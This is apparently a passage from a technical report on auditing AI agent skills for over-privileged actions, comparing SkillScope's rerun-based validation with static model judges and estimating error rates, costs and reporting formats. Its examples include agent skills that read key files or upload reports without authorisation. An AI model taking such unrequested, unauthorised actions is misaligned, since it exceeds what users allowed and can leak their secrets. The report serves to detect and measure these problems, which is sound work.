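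These rates combine errors about necessity with errors about authorisation, but the first still puts an upper limit on how often the rerun test was wrong about acceptable actions, which are both authorised and necessary. If the test calls such an action unnecessary, SkillScope flags it. Assuming the labels are right, the test therefore made this mistake in at most 33 of the 230 cases (14.3%), and in fewer if the authorisation check caused some of the flags.

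The test could have made the opposite mistake, labelling an unnecessary action necessary, many times without adding to the 35 misses. For example, if deleting the key-file read crashes the script, the test wrongly labels the read necessary, but SkillScope still flags it as unauthorised, so the mistake isn't counted as a miss.

The counts for actions show where SkillScope loses real problems and where it removes false ones:

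| | Over-privileged actions (289) | Acceptable actions (1,824) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the static screening | 281 | 129 |
| Still flagged after validation | 279 | 21 |

SkillScope's validation step, which includes the reruns, kept 279 of the 281 correct flags and dropped 108 of the 129 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 68.5% to 93.0%. SkillScope missed ten over-privileged actions. Its static screening had discarded eight of them before validation, so better reruns would have recovered at most two.

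Not all 108 candidates were dropped because of the reruns. Validation also includes the authorisation check, and it drops any candidate whose action the agent never takes when the skill runs.

An action counts as over-privileged if it is over-privileged under at least one request, which makes misses less serious. SkillScope missed 35 cases, but validation lost only two actions because it caught the rest under other requests. The same rule makes false positives more likely as a tester adds requests. If each request had an independent 14.3% chance of producing a wrong flag, an acceptable action tested under five requests would have a 54% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Errors on the same action probably tend to coincide, which would lower that figure.

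### Labels that come from reruns

Two annotators labelled each skill, and a third reviewed the cases they could not agree on. They used the request to decide whether an action was authorised. To decide whether it was necessary, they compared a run with the action to a run without it, using the same two conditions as SkillScope.

It makes sense for annotators to look at paired runs, because whether a task needs an action depends on what happens without it. Labels based only on reading would be a worse standard. But faults in those runs can make the labels wrong. If a toy repository is too simple, the annotators and SkillScope would both call the diff reads unnecessary, and a static judge that called them necessary because they matter in a real repository would be marked wrong. RedundancyBench has the opposite bias, since its labels come from rules and from experts reading the traces.

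The annotators also labeled a skill benign if they found no over-privileged action under the requests they had prepared. SkillScope generates its own requests, which may expose a real problem that the annotators' requests did not. The benchmark would then count a correct flag as a false positive.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a test that separates necessity from authorisation more cleanly. A coding agent does the same task twice, once with all the permissions that the repository's rules request and once with one of them withdrawn, and functional tests check the resulting code. The instructions stay the same in both runs, because deleting them would change what the agent tries to do as well as what it is allowed to do. If the sandbox refuses an operation, the agent can change its plan and continue.

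With this design, the verdict does not depend on a model's opinion or the user's authorisation. But a permission may cover dozens of actions, so showing that the agent needs the permission does not show that it needed every action. Functional tests can also miss losses they were not written to detect.

The SkillScope comparison used only GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. By October 2026, Canale and Soulis were testing GPT-6.1 Sol. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. A stronger model would probably help both versions, since SkillScope also uses a model to compare the runs. The static judge made 43 errors against SkillScope's 11, so it has more room to improve and the gap may well have narrowed. But the static judge could still lack facts that only a run supplies, such as whether the agent finds the same information elsewhere.

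Some newer work suggests that static decisions about permissions are still unreliable. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they did not. This is the same mix of errors, but without a rate to compare with SkillScope's.

A static judge's error rate can also change even when its input stays the same. Mohammadi ran a judge in August and again in October with the same prompt, giving it only the agent's request and reply. It made the same decision both times on 289 of 400 runs. Some inserted faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge could only guess whether they were there. Its detection rate for these faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A judge that was given every step repeated 392 of its 400 decisions.

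More recent models also sometimes give a different answer when asked again. Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice to find the decisive step in 62 failed runs, and it chose the same step both times in 74% of them. Its average score hardly changed, so verdicts on particular actions can change even when the average is fairly stable. SkillScope's static judge might likewise make somewhat more or fewer than 43 errors if asked again.

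### From 200 skills to 68,312

Half of the benchmark's skills are over-privileged, which is a much larger share than a tester should expect in a marketplace. This matters because a rare problem produces few correct flags, while the many harmless skills keep producing false ones. Let π be the share of skills that are over-privileged, s the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of benign skills that it flags. Then

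share of flags that are correct = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)].

With the benchmark's error rates, the two versions would do as follows:

| Skills that are over-privileged | Correct flags with reruns | Correct flags with a static judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 77% |
| 10% | 64% | 27% |
| 4% | 40% | 12% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

When Wu and colleagues ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it flagged 6,590, or 9.65%. If it caught 95% of over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6% of benign ones, then

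0.95π + 0.06(1 − π) = 0.0965,

so π is about 4.1%. Only about 2,660 of the 6,590 flags would be correct, or 40%.

In a human audit of 300 flagged skills, reviewers confirmed 189 of the 200 whose problems came only from instructions and 93 of the 100 that involved code. Weighted by how common each kind is, an estimated 94.16% of flags are correct, with a 95% interval of 91.5–96.9%.

If the audit is right, SkillScope wrongly flagged about 0.6% of benign skills in the marketplaces, a tenth of its rate on the benchmark. Chance cannot explain the difference, because at a true rate of 0.6%, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 100 benign skills would contain six or more false positives.

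One likely explanation is that the benchmark's benign skills were harder. The researchers sampled skills to cover many kinds of operation, such as network access and running commands, and the 200 skills contained 2,113 actions, about 10.6 each. In the marketplaces, SkillScope extracted 77,190 actions from 68,312 skills, about 1.1 each. A skill with fewer actions has fewer chances to be wrongly flagged. In the benchmark, SkillScope wrongly flagged 1.2% of acceptable actions. At that rate, about 1.3% of benign skills averaging 1.1 actions would be wrongly flagged, and 88% of the 6,590 flags would be correct.

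That calculation assumes the two counts measure the same thing. The 77,190 actions are "unique", so if SkillScope counted an action shared by several skills only once, the real number per skill would be higher and the explanation weaker.

A second calculation does not use the number of actions. Static screening found at least one candidate in 8,328 of the marketplace skills, and validation confirmed 6,590 of these, or 79%. On the benchmark, validation kept 99% of real candidates and 16% of false ones. If the same rates applied here, about 76% of the 8,328 skills would have a real problem, and 95% of the confirmations would be correct. This assumes one candidate per skill, but using the actual average of 1.4 only lowers the 95% to about 93%.

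The same benchmark therefore implies that either 40% or 95% of the flags are correct, depending on which of its error rates carry over to the marketplaces. The figures differ because screening found no candidates in 88% of marketplace skills, so validation could not wrongly flag them. This makes the 95% figure more plausible, although it assumes that false candidates are as easy to reject in the marketplaces as in the benchmark.

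The audit's reviewers may also have approved too many flags, because they saw SkillScope's own explanation of each one along with the traces and outputs it had collected. A persuasive explanation could lead them to accept a doubtful case, and a faulty ablation would lead them to the same wrong conclusion as SkillScope. But this cannot easily explain the whole gap. If only 40% of flags were correct, the reviewers would have had to approve nine out of ten wrong ones to reach 94%. If 88% were correct, they would have had to approve about half of the wrong ones, which is more plausible.

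The true figure is therefore probably much closer to the audit's 94% than to 40%, though it may be somewhat below 94%. Reviewers could settle this by judging a mix of flagged and unflagged skills without seeing the explanation or knowing which skills were flagged.

Such a mixture would also help with false negatives, which the audit did not cover. Reviewers looked only at skills and actions that SkillScope had picked out, leaving the other 61,722 skills unchecked. If reviewers examined 299 of these at random and found no problems, the rate of missed skills could still be as high as 1%, or about 600 skills.

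### Static usefulness in search

SkillScope asked its static judge directly whether an action was necessary. Researchers sometimes use a simpler measure, such as whether a piece of text looks relevant, and hope that it reflects what the agent needed. *Bridge Evidence* tested whether it does, on a search agent that used a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using Wikipedia.

Each document the agent read received two scores. The static score measured how much better a model answered the question with only that document than with no document. For the causal score, the researchers deleted the document, let the agent continue, and combined the changes in the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.026, which is practically zero.

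In one question, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but did not give her party. A model with only that passage could not answer the question, so the passage scored zero on the static measure. But the agent needed her name for its next search, which found the party.

But the static score had little chance of predicting anything. The model that read single documents almost always failed, and its answers scored an average of 0.017 out of 1 with a document and 0.012 without. Only 3.3% of the observations had a positive static score. The researchers therefore tried a different static measure, based on the search engine's rankings, on the 9,600 observations where its two rankings agreed. About 27% of these scored high, but the correlation with the causal score was still near zero (−0.016).

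Random variation between runs could also have hidden a real relationship, since noise in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. The result that 36% of the documents helped the agent despite looking useless is not separate evidence because, as the researchers point out, 35.6% would fall in that group if the two scores were unrelated.

The study supports only the conclusion that how useful a document looks on its own is a poor guide to whether the agent needed it. It did not test a judge that reads the whole trace, which could detect that Lingle's name appears in the next search. Names found mainly in relevant documents reappeared in the next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones, so this clue would usually be missing. The causal score also counts a document as helpful if it only saved the agent a turn, which does not make it necessary.

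### Reruns with an insensitive judge

Running the task twice helps little if the tester cannot recognise a worse result. In Gurram's experiment with wrong arguments, a vote of three language models detected only a fraction of the extra errors that a checking program found. Even in the 376 pairs where the wrong call ran without raising an error, the program measured a rise in the error rate of 44.7 percentage points, while the models' vote showed a rise of 9.6.

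A difference this large can reverse a tester's conclusion. Suppose the tester tolerates a loss of up to ten points. Across all the pairs, the 95% interval for the models' estimate is −0.2 to 5.6 points, so the tester would conclude that the wrong argument did no serious harm. The program's interval is 18.4 to 25.5 points, which shows that the harm was serious.

The judge models missed most of the effect because they marked 67% of answers wrong even when the argument was correct, which left few answers that could change from right to wrong. A tester can detect this problem in advance by checking how many control runs the judge accepts. For one agent, DeepSeek-V3, the judge models scored the results 6.3 points better with the wrong argument, while the program found that the error rate had risen by 32.6 points.

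This is evidence about checking results, not about deciding from a record whether an action was necessary. The models never saw the correct values, so their task was harder than that of a judge with both traces. The change also introduced a wrong argument rather than removing an action. An agent may never notice that a plausible answer is about the wrong city, but it may try again if it gets no answer.

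Two of the seven agents hardly reacted to the wrong argument. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with that argument, so its weak reaction isn't evidence of robustness. It usually wrote the tool call and a final answer together, and the surrounding program accepted the answer without executing the call. Removing such a call would change nothing, so an ablation test would classify it as unnecessary. The tester should confirm that the action ran in the original run, since a trace of what the model wrote may include calls that were never executed.

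### Agreement with labels and success in reruns

Most tests of static judges measure how often the judges agree with a label. Canale and Soulis checked whether this measure would rank models in the same order as rerunning the task. For each of their 62 failed runs, the label was the step that the other models blamed most often. They then compared how often each of 13 models chose the labeled step with how well its proposed replacements repaired the runs.

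The models' rankings for agreement with the label and for repairs had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the label most often, in 87% of runs, but came eighth for repairs. Grok 4.7 came first for repairs and third for agreement.

This is weak evidence that labels and reruns measure different things. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. The ranking by repairs was also unreliable. When Canale and Soulis split the runs into two random halves and ranked the models on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.47, about as low as the correlation between the labels and the repairs.

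The labels carried some information. Repairs averaged 48.1 points when models chose the most commonly blamed step and 30.5 when they chose another, although the runs in the two groups differed. The labels are also only loosely connected to necessity, because they concern mistakes in failed runs and a step can have several good repairs. In a failed refund, for example, the agent could read the policy earlier or correct the amount later.

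A more serious problem with labels is that a judge may match them without understanding the run. According to Canale and Soulis, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always blaming the last step was correct in 67–96% of cases on existing benchmarks. The same rule was only about as accurate as chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. In the repair test, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

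Many of these failures may have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs from τ-bench and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most failures had no such change, because the agent had left something out rather than done something wrong. In those cases, they placed the label where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run.

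A benchmark for necessity could have a similar shortcut. If most of its unnecessary actions were uploads, a rule that flagged every upload would score well, even though it would wrongly flag uploads the user had asked for. Comparing a judge with a few such rules would show how much of the judge's score depends on reading the request.

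## What reruns cost and which actions to rerun

In the SkillScope comparison, reruns made far fewer errors than a static judge, but few testers can afford to rerun a task for every action. Suppose a run has T steps, with one action in each. If the tester removes the action at step t and lets the agent continue, the new run takes about T − t more steps. Testing every action once therefore takes

(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = T(T − 1)/2 steps.

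For a 60-step run this is 1,770 steps, and five repetitions bring it to 8,850. Control runs from the same steps double that. If the tester restarts the whole task each time, every ablated run is longer, but all of them can share one set of control runs, so the total is about the same:

| Tests on a 60-step run, with five repetitions | Agent steps |
|---|---|
| Every action, continuing from the removal, no control runs | 8,850 |
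| Every action, continuing from the removal, with control runs | 17,700 |
| Every action, restarting the task, with one shared set of control runs | 18,000 |
| Five actions only, continuing from the removal, with control runs | about 1,475 |

Input tokens grow faster than the number of steps, because the model usually processes the whole history again at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, testing each action once in a run of T steps takes 2(T − 1)/3 times the input tokens of the original run. That is about 39 times for a 60-step run, or about 393 times with five repetitions and control runs. Providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed, but this cached text still made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost in *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents that Liu and Li cite.

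For their repair benchmark, Canale and Soulis ran 6,258 continuations, which took 39,451 agent steps. The continuations averaged about six steps each, while the failed runs averaged 66. The continuations were probably short because 60% of the proposed repairs came in the last quarter of a run. Removing every action in turn would take about 32 steps per continuation on average. The study used 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens, including those used by the models that proposed repairs. The agents were all small models, and Canale and Soulis estimate that a frontier model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power per repair.

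### Preparation, waiting and payback

Before the first rerun, someone has to build the sandbox, the mock services and the test data. The checker is also worth testing at this stage, because that needs no model. Canale and Soulis confirmed on 720 generated tasks that a correct solution always passed and that doing nothing always failed. To find runs stable enough to use, they then replayed each of 65 successful runs five times, for a total of 325 continuations. Only 41 of the runs succeeded again in at least four of the five replays.

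The waiting time is easier to reduce because the continuations don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. At an assumed ten seconds per step, running 8,850 steps one after another takes about 25 hours. With enough copies of the environment, all the continuations could finish in about ten minutes.

Reruns done only to save money take a long time to pay for themselves. Testing one action in the middle of a 60-step run, with five ablated runs and five control runs, takes about 300 steps. Only if the action turns out to be unnecessary can deleting it make up for those steps, and at one step saved per run, that takes about 300 future runs. A reliable agent needs 60 runs in each group for a ten-point tolerance, which raises the number of future runs to about 3,600. But if an action could leak secret keys, preventing one leak may be worth more than the whole test. According to Liu and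 Li, no existing system uses evidence about each action's contribution to improve an agent while accounting for the cost of that evidence.

### SkillScope's token accounts

Wu and colleagues report the tokens that SkillScope used on their 200 labelled skills:

| Stage | Units | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the graph | 200 skills | 200 | 0.469 | 2,350 |
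| Screen the actions | 2,113 actions | 2,113 | 2.387 | 1,130 |
| Write test requests | 261 paths | 261 | 0.229 | 880 |
| Validate | 737 cases | 2,211 | 4.389 | 5,960 |
| Put actions behind conditions | 279 actions | 666 | 1.862 | 6,670 |
| Total | 200 skills | 5,451 | 9.337 | 46,690 |

Validation accounts for 47% of the tokens, but this figure almost certainly excludes the reruns. The 2,211 validation calls work out to exactly three per case, which matches the three questions in SkillScope's judge prompts, about permission, core flow and the user's goal. The calls average about 1,900 input tokens and 83 output tokens, which is consistent with short verdicts. An agent that takes five actions would normally need more than three calls for a single run, and each case compares two runs.

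The accounts have no other entry for the agent's runs, so we don't know how many tokens the reruns used. The 737 cases needed 737 ablated runs and, if cases with the same request shared an original run, about 249 original runs. At an assumed 50,000 tokens per run, these 986 runs would have used 49 million tokens, five times the reported total. The accounts may also leave out retries. SkillScope calls the judge again when an answer fails its checks, so three calls per case would be the full count only if every answer passed the first time.

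### A working order

Because screening an action costs so much less than rerunning a task, it makes sense to start with the cheapest methods:

1. **Rules.** Flag exact duplicates and failed calls, with the exceptions described earlier, such as a test repeated after an edit.
2. **A static screen.** Have a judge pass on every action that might be unnecessary. Tune it to miss little, because an action that it wrongly passes on costs only a run.
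3. **One ablated run** for each remaining action.
4. **Repetitions**, but only where a wrong verdict would be costly or the first result is unclear, for example because the agent finished the task by a riskier route.

The tester can save runs by stopping once the remaining ones cannot change the verdict. Suppose the tester plans nine more ablated runs and will call the action necessary if at least three fail. The third failure or the seventh success decides the verdict, so the tester can skip the rest. However, stopping whenever the results look convincing makes wrong verdicts more likely.

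A step limit stops an agent stuck in a loop from using up the budget, but a run that reaches the limit has not necessarily failed. Of the runs Canale and Soulis collected, 31 reached the limit, and in 26 of these the agent had already completed the task. The tester should therefore run the checker on the state at the limit.

Continuations from the same step begin with the same history, so the server can process that history once and reuse the work if the continuations start close together in time. A full restart with an edited skill benefits less because the edit comes near the beginning of the text, and the server has to process everything after it again. Repeated runs with the same edited skill can still reuse the work on their shared opening.

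Saved runs can also replace new ones. The 13 models in the repair benchmark proposed 792 valid repairs, but these covered only 169 combinations of run and step. Sharing one set of five control runs per combination reduced the number of control runs needed from 3,960 to 845. But an unlucky set distorts every comparison that uses it. Saved runs also go out of date when the environment or a hosted model changes. Canale and Soulis store a hash of each task's starting state, and their program does not score a task if its starting state no longer matches the hash.

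A small model is a reasonable choice for writing the test requests. When Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for this, its requests triggered 238 of the 261 intended paths, compared with 249 for GPT-5.1. It was much worse at judging the reruns, wrongly flagging twice as many acceptable cases. A small model is still reasonable for a first screen of the reruns if the tester checks how much it misses. The agent under test has to keep the same model, since another model may need different actions.

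If the tester only wants an average, such as the share of waste in a workflow, it is better to test many actions once each than a few actions many times. When Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores with one continuation per repair instead of five, a model's average over the 62 failed runs changed by only 3.2 points.

### A budget for 1,000 actions

Suppose 50 tasks contain 20 actions each, and 200 of the 1,000 actions are unnecessary. The following rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements:

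- The rules flag 52 actions, 50 of them correctly.
- The screen passes on 140 of the other 150 unnecessary actions and 160 of the other 798 necessary ones.
- The agent completes the task 90% of the time with all its actions or without an unnecessary one, and 20% of the time without a necessary one.
- The checker makes no mistakes.

Every run starts the task from the beginning. If the task fails on the first run without an action, that action counts as necessary. If it succeeds, the task is rerun without the action up to nine more times, under the stopping rule above.

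| Stage | Actions tested | Ablated runs | False positives if the tester stops here | False negatives if the tester stops here | Actions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 150 | 948 |
| Static screen | 948 | 0 | 162 | 10 | 300 |
| One ablated run | 300 | 300 | 34 | 24 | 158 |
| Repetitions | 158 | about 1,080 | 2 | 31 | 0 |

The error columns assume that a tester who stops after the rules keeps all other actions, while one who stops later removes every action passed on to the next stage. A tester who stops after one ablated run would still remove 34 necessary actions. The repetitions correctly identify 32 of these but also mislabel seven unnecessary actions as necessary. They take 1,080 runs with early stopping and would take 1,422 without it.

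Ten control runs for each of the 50 tasks add 500 runs, for a total of about 1,880. Testing all 1,000 actions ten times each, with the same control runs, would take 10,500 runs. Rerunning each task once with all its apparently unnecessary actions removed together would add 50 runs and give a first indication of whether some of those actions can substitute for one another.

The repetitions work well here because removing a necessary action has a large effect. If a removal cut the success rate only from 90% to 75%, the action would pass all the tests 45% of the time. If a loss of that size matters, the tester needs the much larger groups calculated earlier.

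Which results to repeat depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to delete actions safely should repeat the successes, as in the table. A security reviewer should also repeat the 142 failures, because 14 of them involve unnecessary actions. Repeating the failures under the same rule would take about 590 more runs and find about 13 of the 14.

The screen may miss more unnecessary actions than assumed. SkillScope's screen kept 97% of over-privileged actions, but the judges in RedundancyBench did far worse at finding redundant steps. If the screen missed 60 unnecessary actions instead of ten, no later stage would find them. The tester can check by randomly choosing 50 of the actions the screen dropped and rerunning the task without each one. About four of the 50 would be unnecessary if the screen had missed 60, and probably one or none if it had missed ten.

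A second screen would use far fewer tokens than the runs. At SkillScope's rate, screening 948 actions takes about 1.1 million tokens. If each of the 1,880 runs took 20 model calls of 5,000 tokens, the runs would use 188 million. The tester could therefore have two different judges screen the actions and send any action that either one flags on to the reruns.

### When a static judgement is the only choice

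A static judgement is the only choice when an action is irreversible and no mock can imitate the service, or when the tester has no sandbox. It is also the only choice when someone has to decide before the action runs, because there is no completed run to compare with.

Canale and Soulis tested judgements of this last kind. Five models reviewed each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, in 87 recorded runs before the action took effect. Each model could replace one action per run and was not told how the run would end. Reruns then measured the effect of the replacement. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate of the 62 failing runs by 45.5 percentage points and intervened in only two of the 25 successful runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs gained 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it was given the whole failed run. Static judgement can take a lot of compute, as the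 reviews used between about 8,600 and 79,000 output tokens per run, depending on the model.

These models were used to find mistakes rather than unnecessary actions, but a tester can use the same method. To estimate how often the judge is wrong, the tester can first have it assess similar actions that can be rerun, then compare its answers with the rerun results. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the error rate may differ for actions that cannot be rerun.

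A verdict reached only by reading the trace should be reported as untested. Liu and Li propose recording, for each event in a trace, whether the action is reversible and whether the evidence is a proxy such as a score, a dependency between pieces of information, or a counterfactual run. If no rerun is possible, the field for the action's effect stays empty, because a zero would imply that someone had measured the effect and found none. For a deleted customer record, the verdict might read: "We judged the deletion unnecessary from the trace but did not rerun the task without it, because the service has no test account."

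### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to know what the verdict covers and how it could be wrong. The example below is a made-up verdict on the repository assistant's upload:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | The upload of the report to the team's server |
| Request and standard of completion | A local summary that names the risky commits and is on disk |
| Agent | Model, version, temperature, version of the skill and dates of the runs |
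| Type of evidence | Ablated runs with control runs |
| Removal and continuation | The upload function returned without sending anything, and each run restarted the task |
| Environment | A new container for each run and a mock server that stored what it received |
| Results | 57 of 60 control runs and 57 of 60 ablated runs completed the task, with none excluded |
| Effect and tolerance | No measured loss, an upper limit of 6.5 points and a tolerance of 10 |
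| Stopping rule | 60 runs per group, decided in advance |
| Checker or judge | A program checked the files and the server, and a model compared the report with the diffs; the model's error rate on a labelled sample |
| Permission | Assessed separately: the request did not permit the upload |
| Limits | One request, with only this action removed; the verdict does not apply if the user asks for synchronisation |
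| Cost | Tokens for the agent's runs and for the judge, listed separately |
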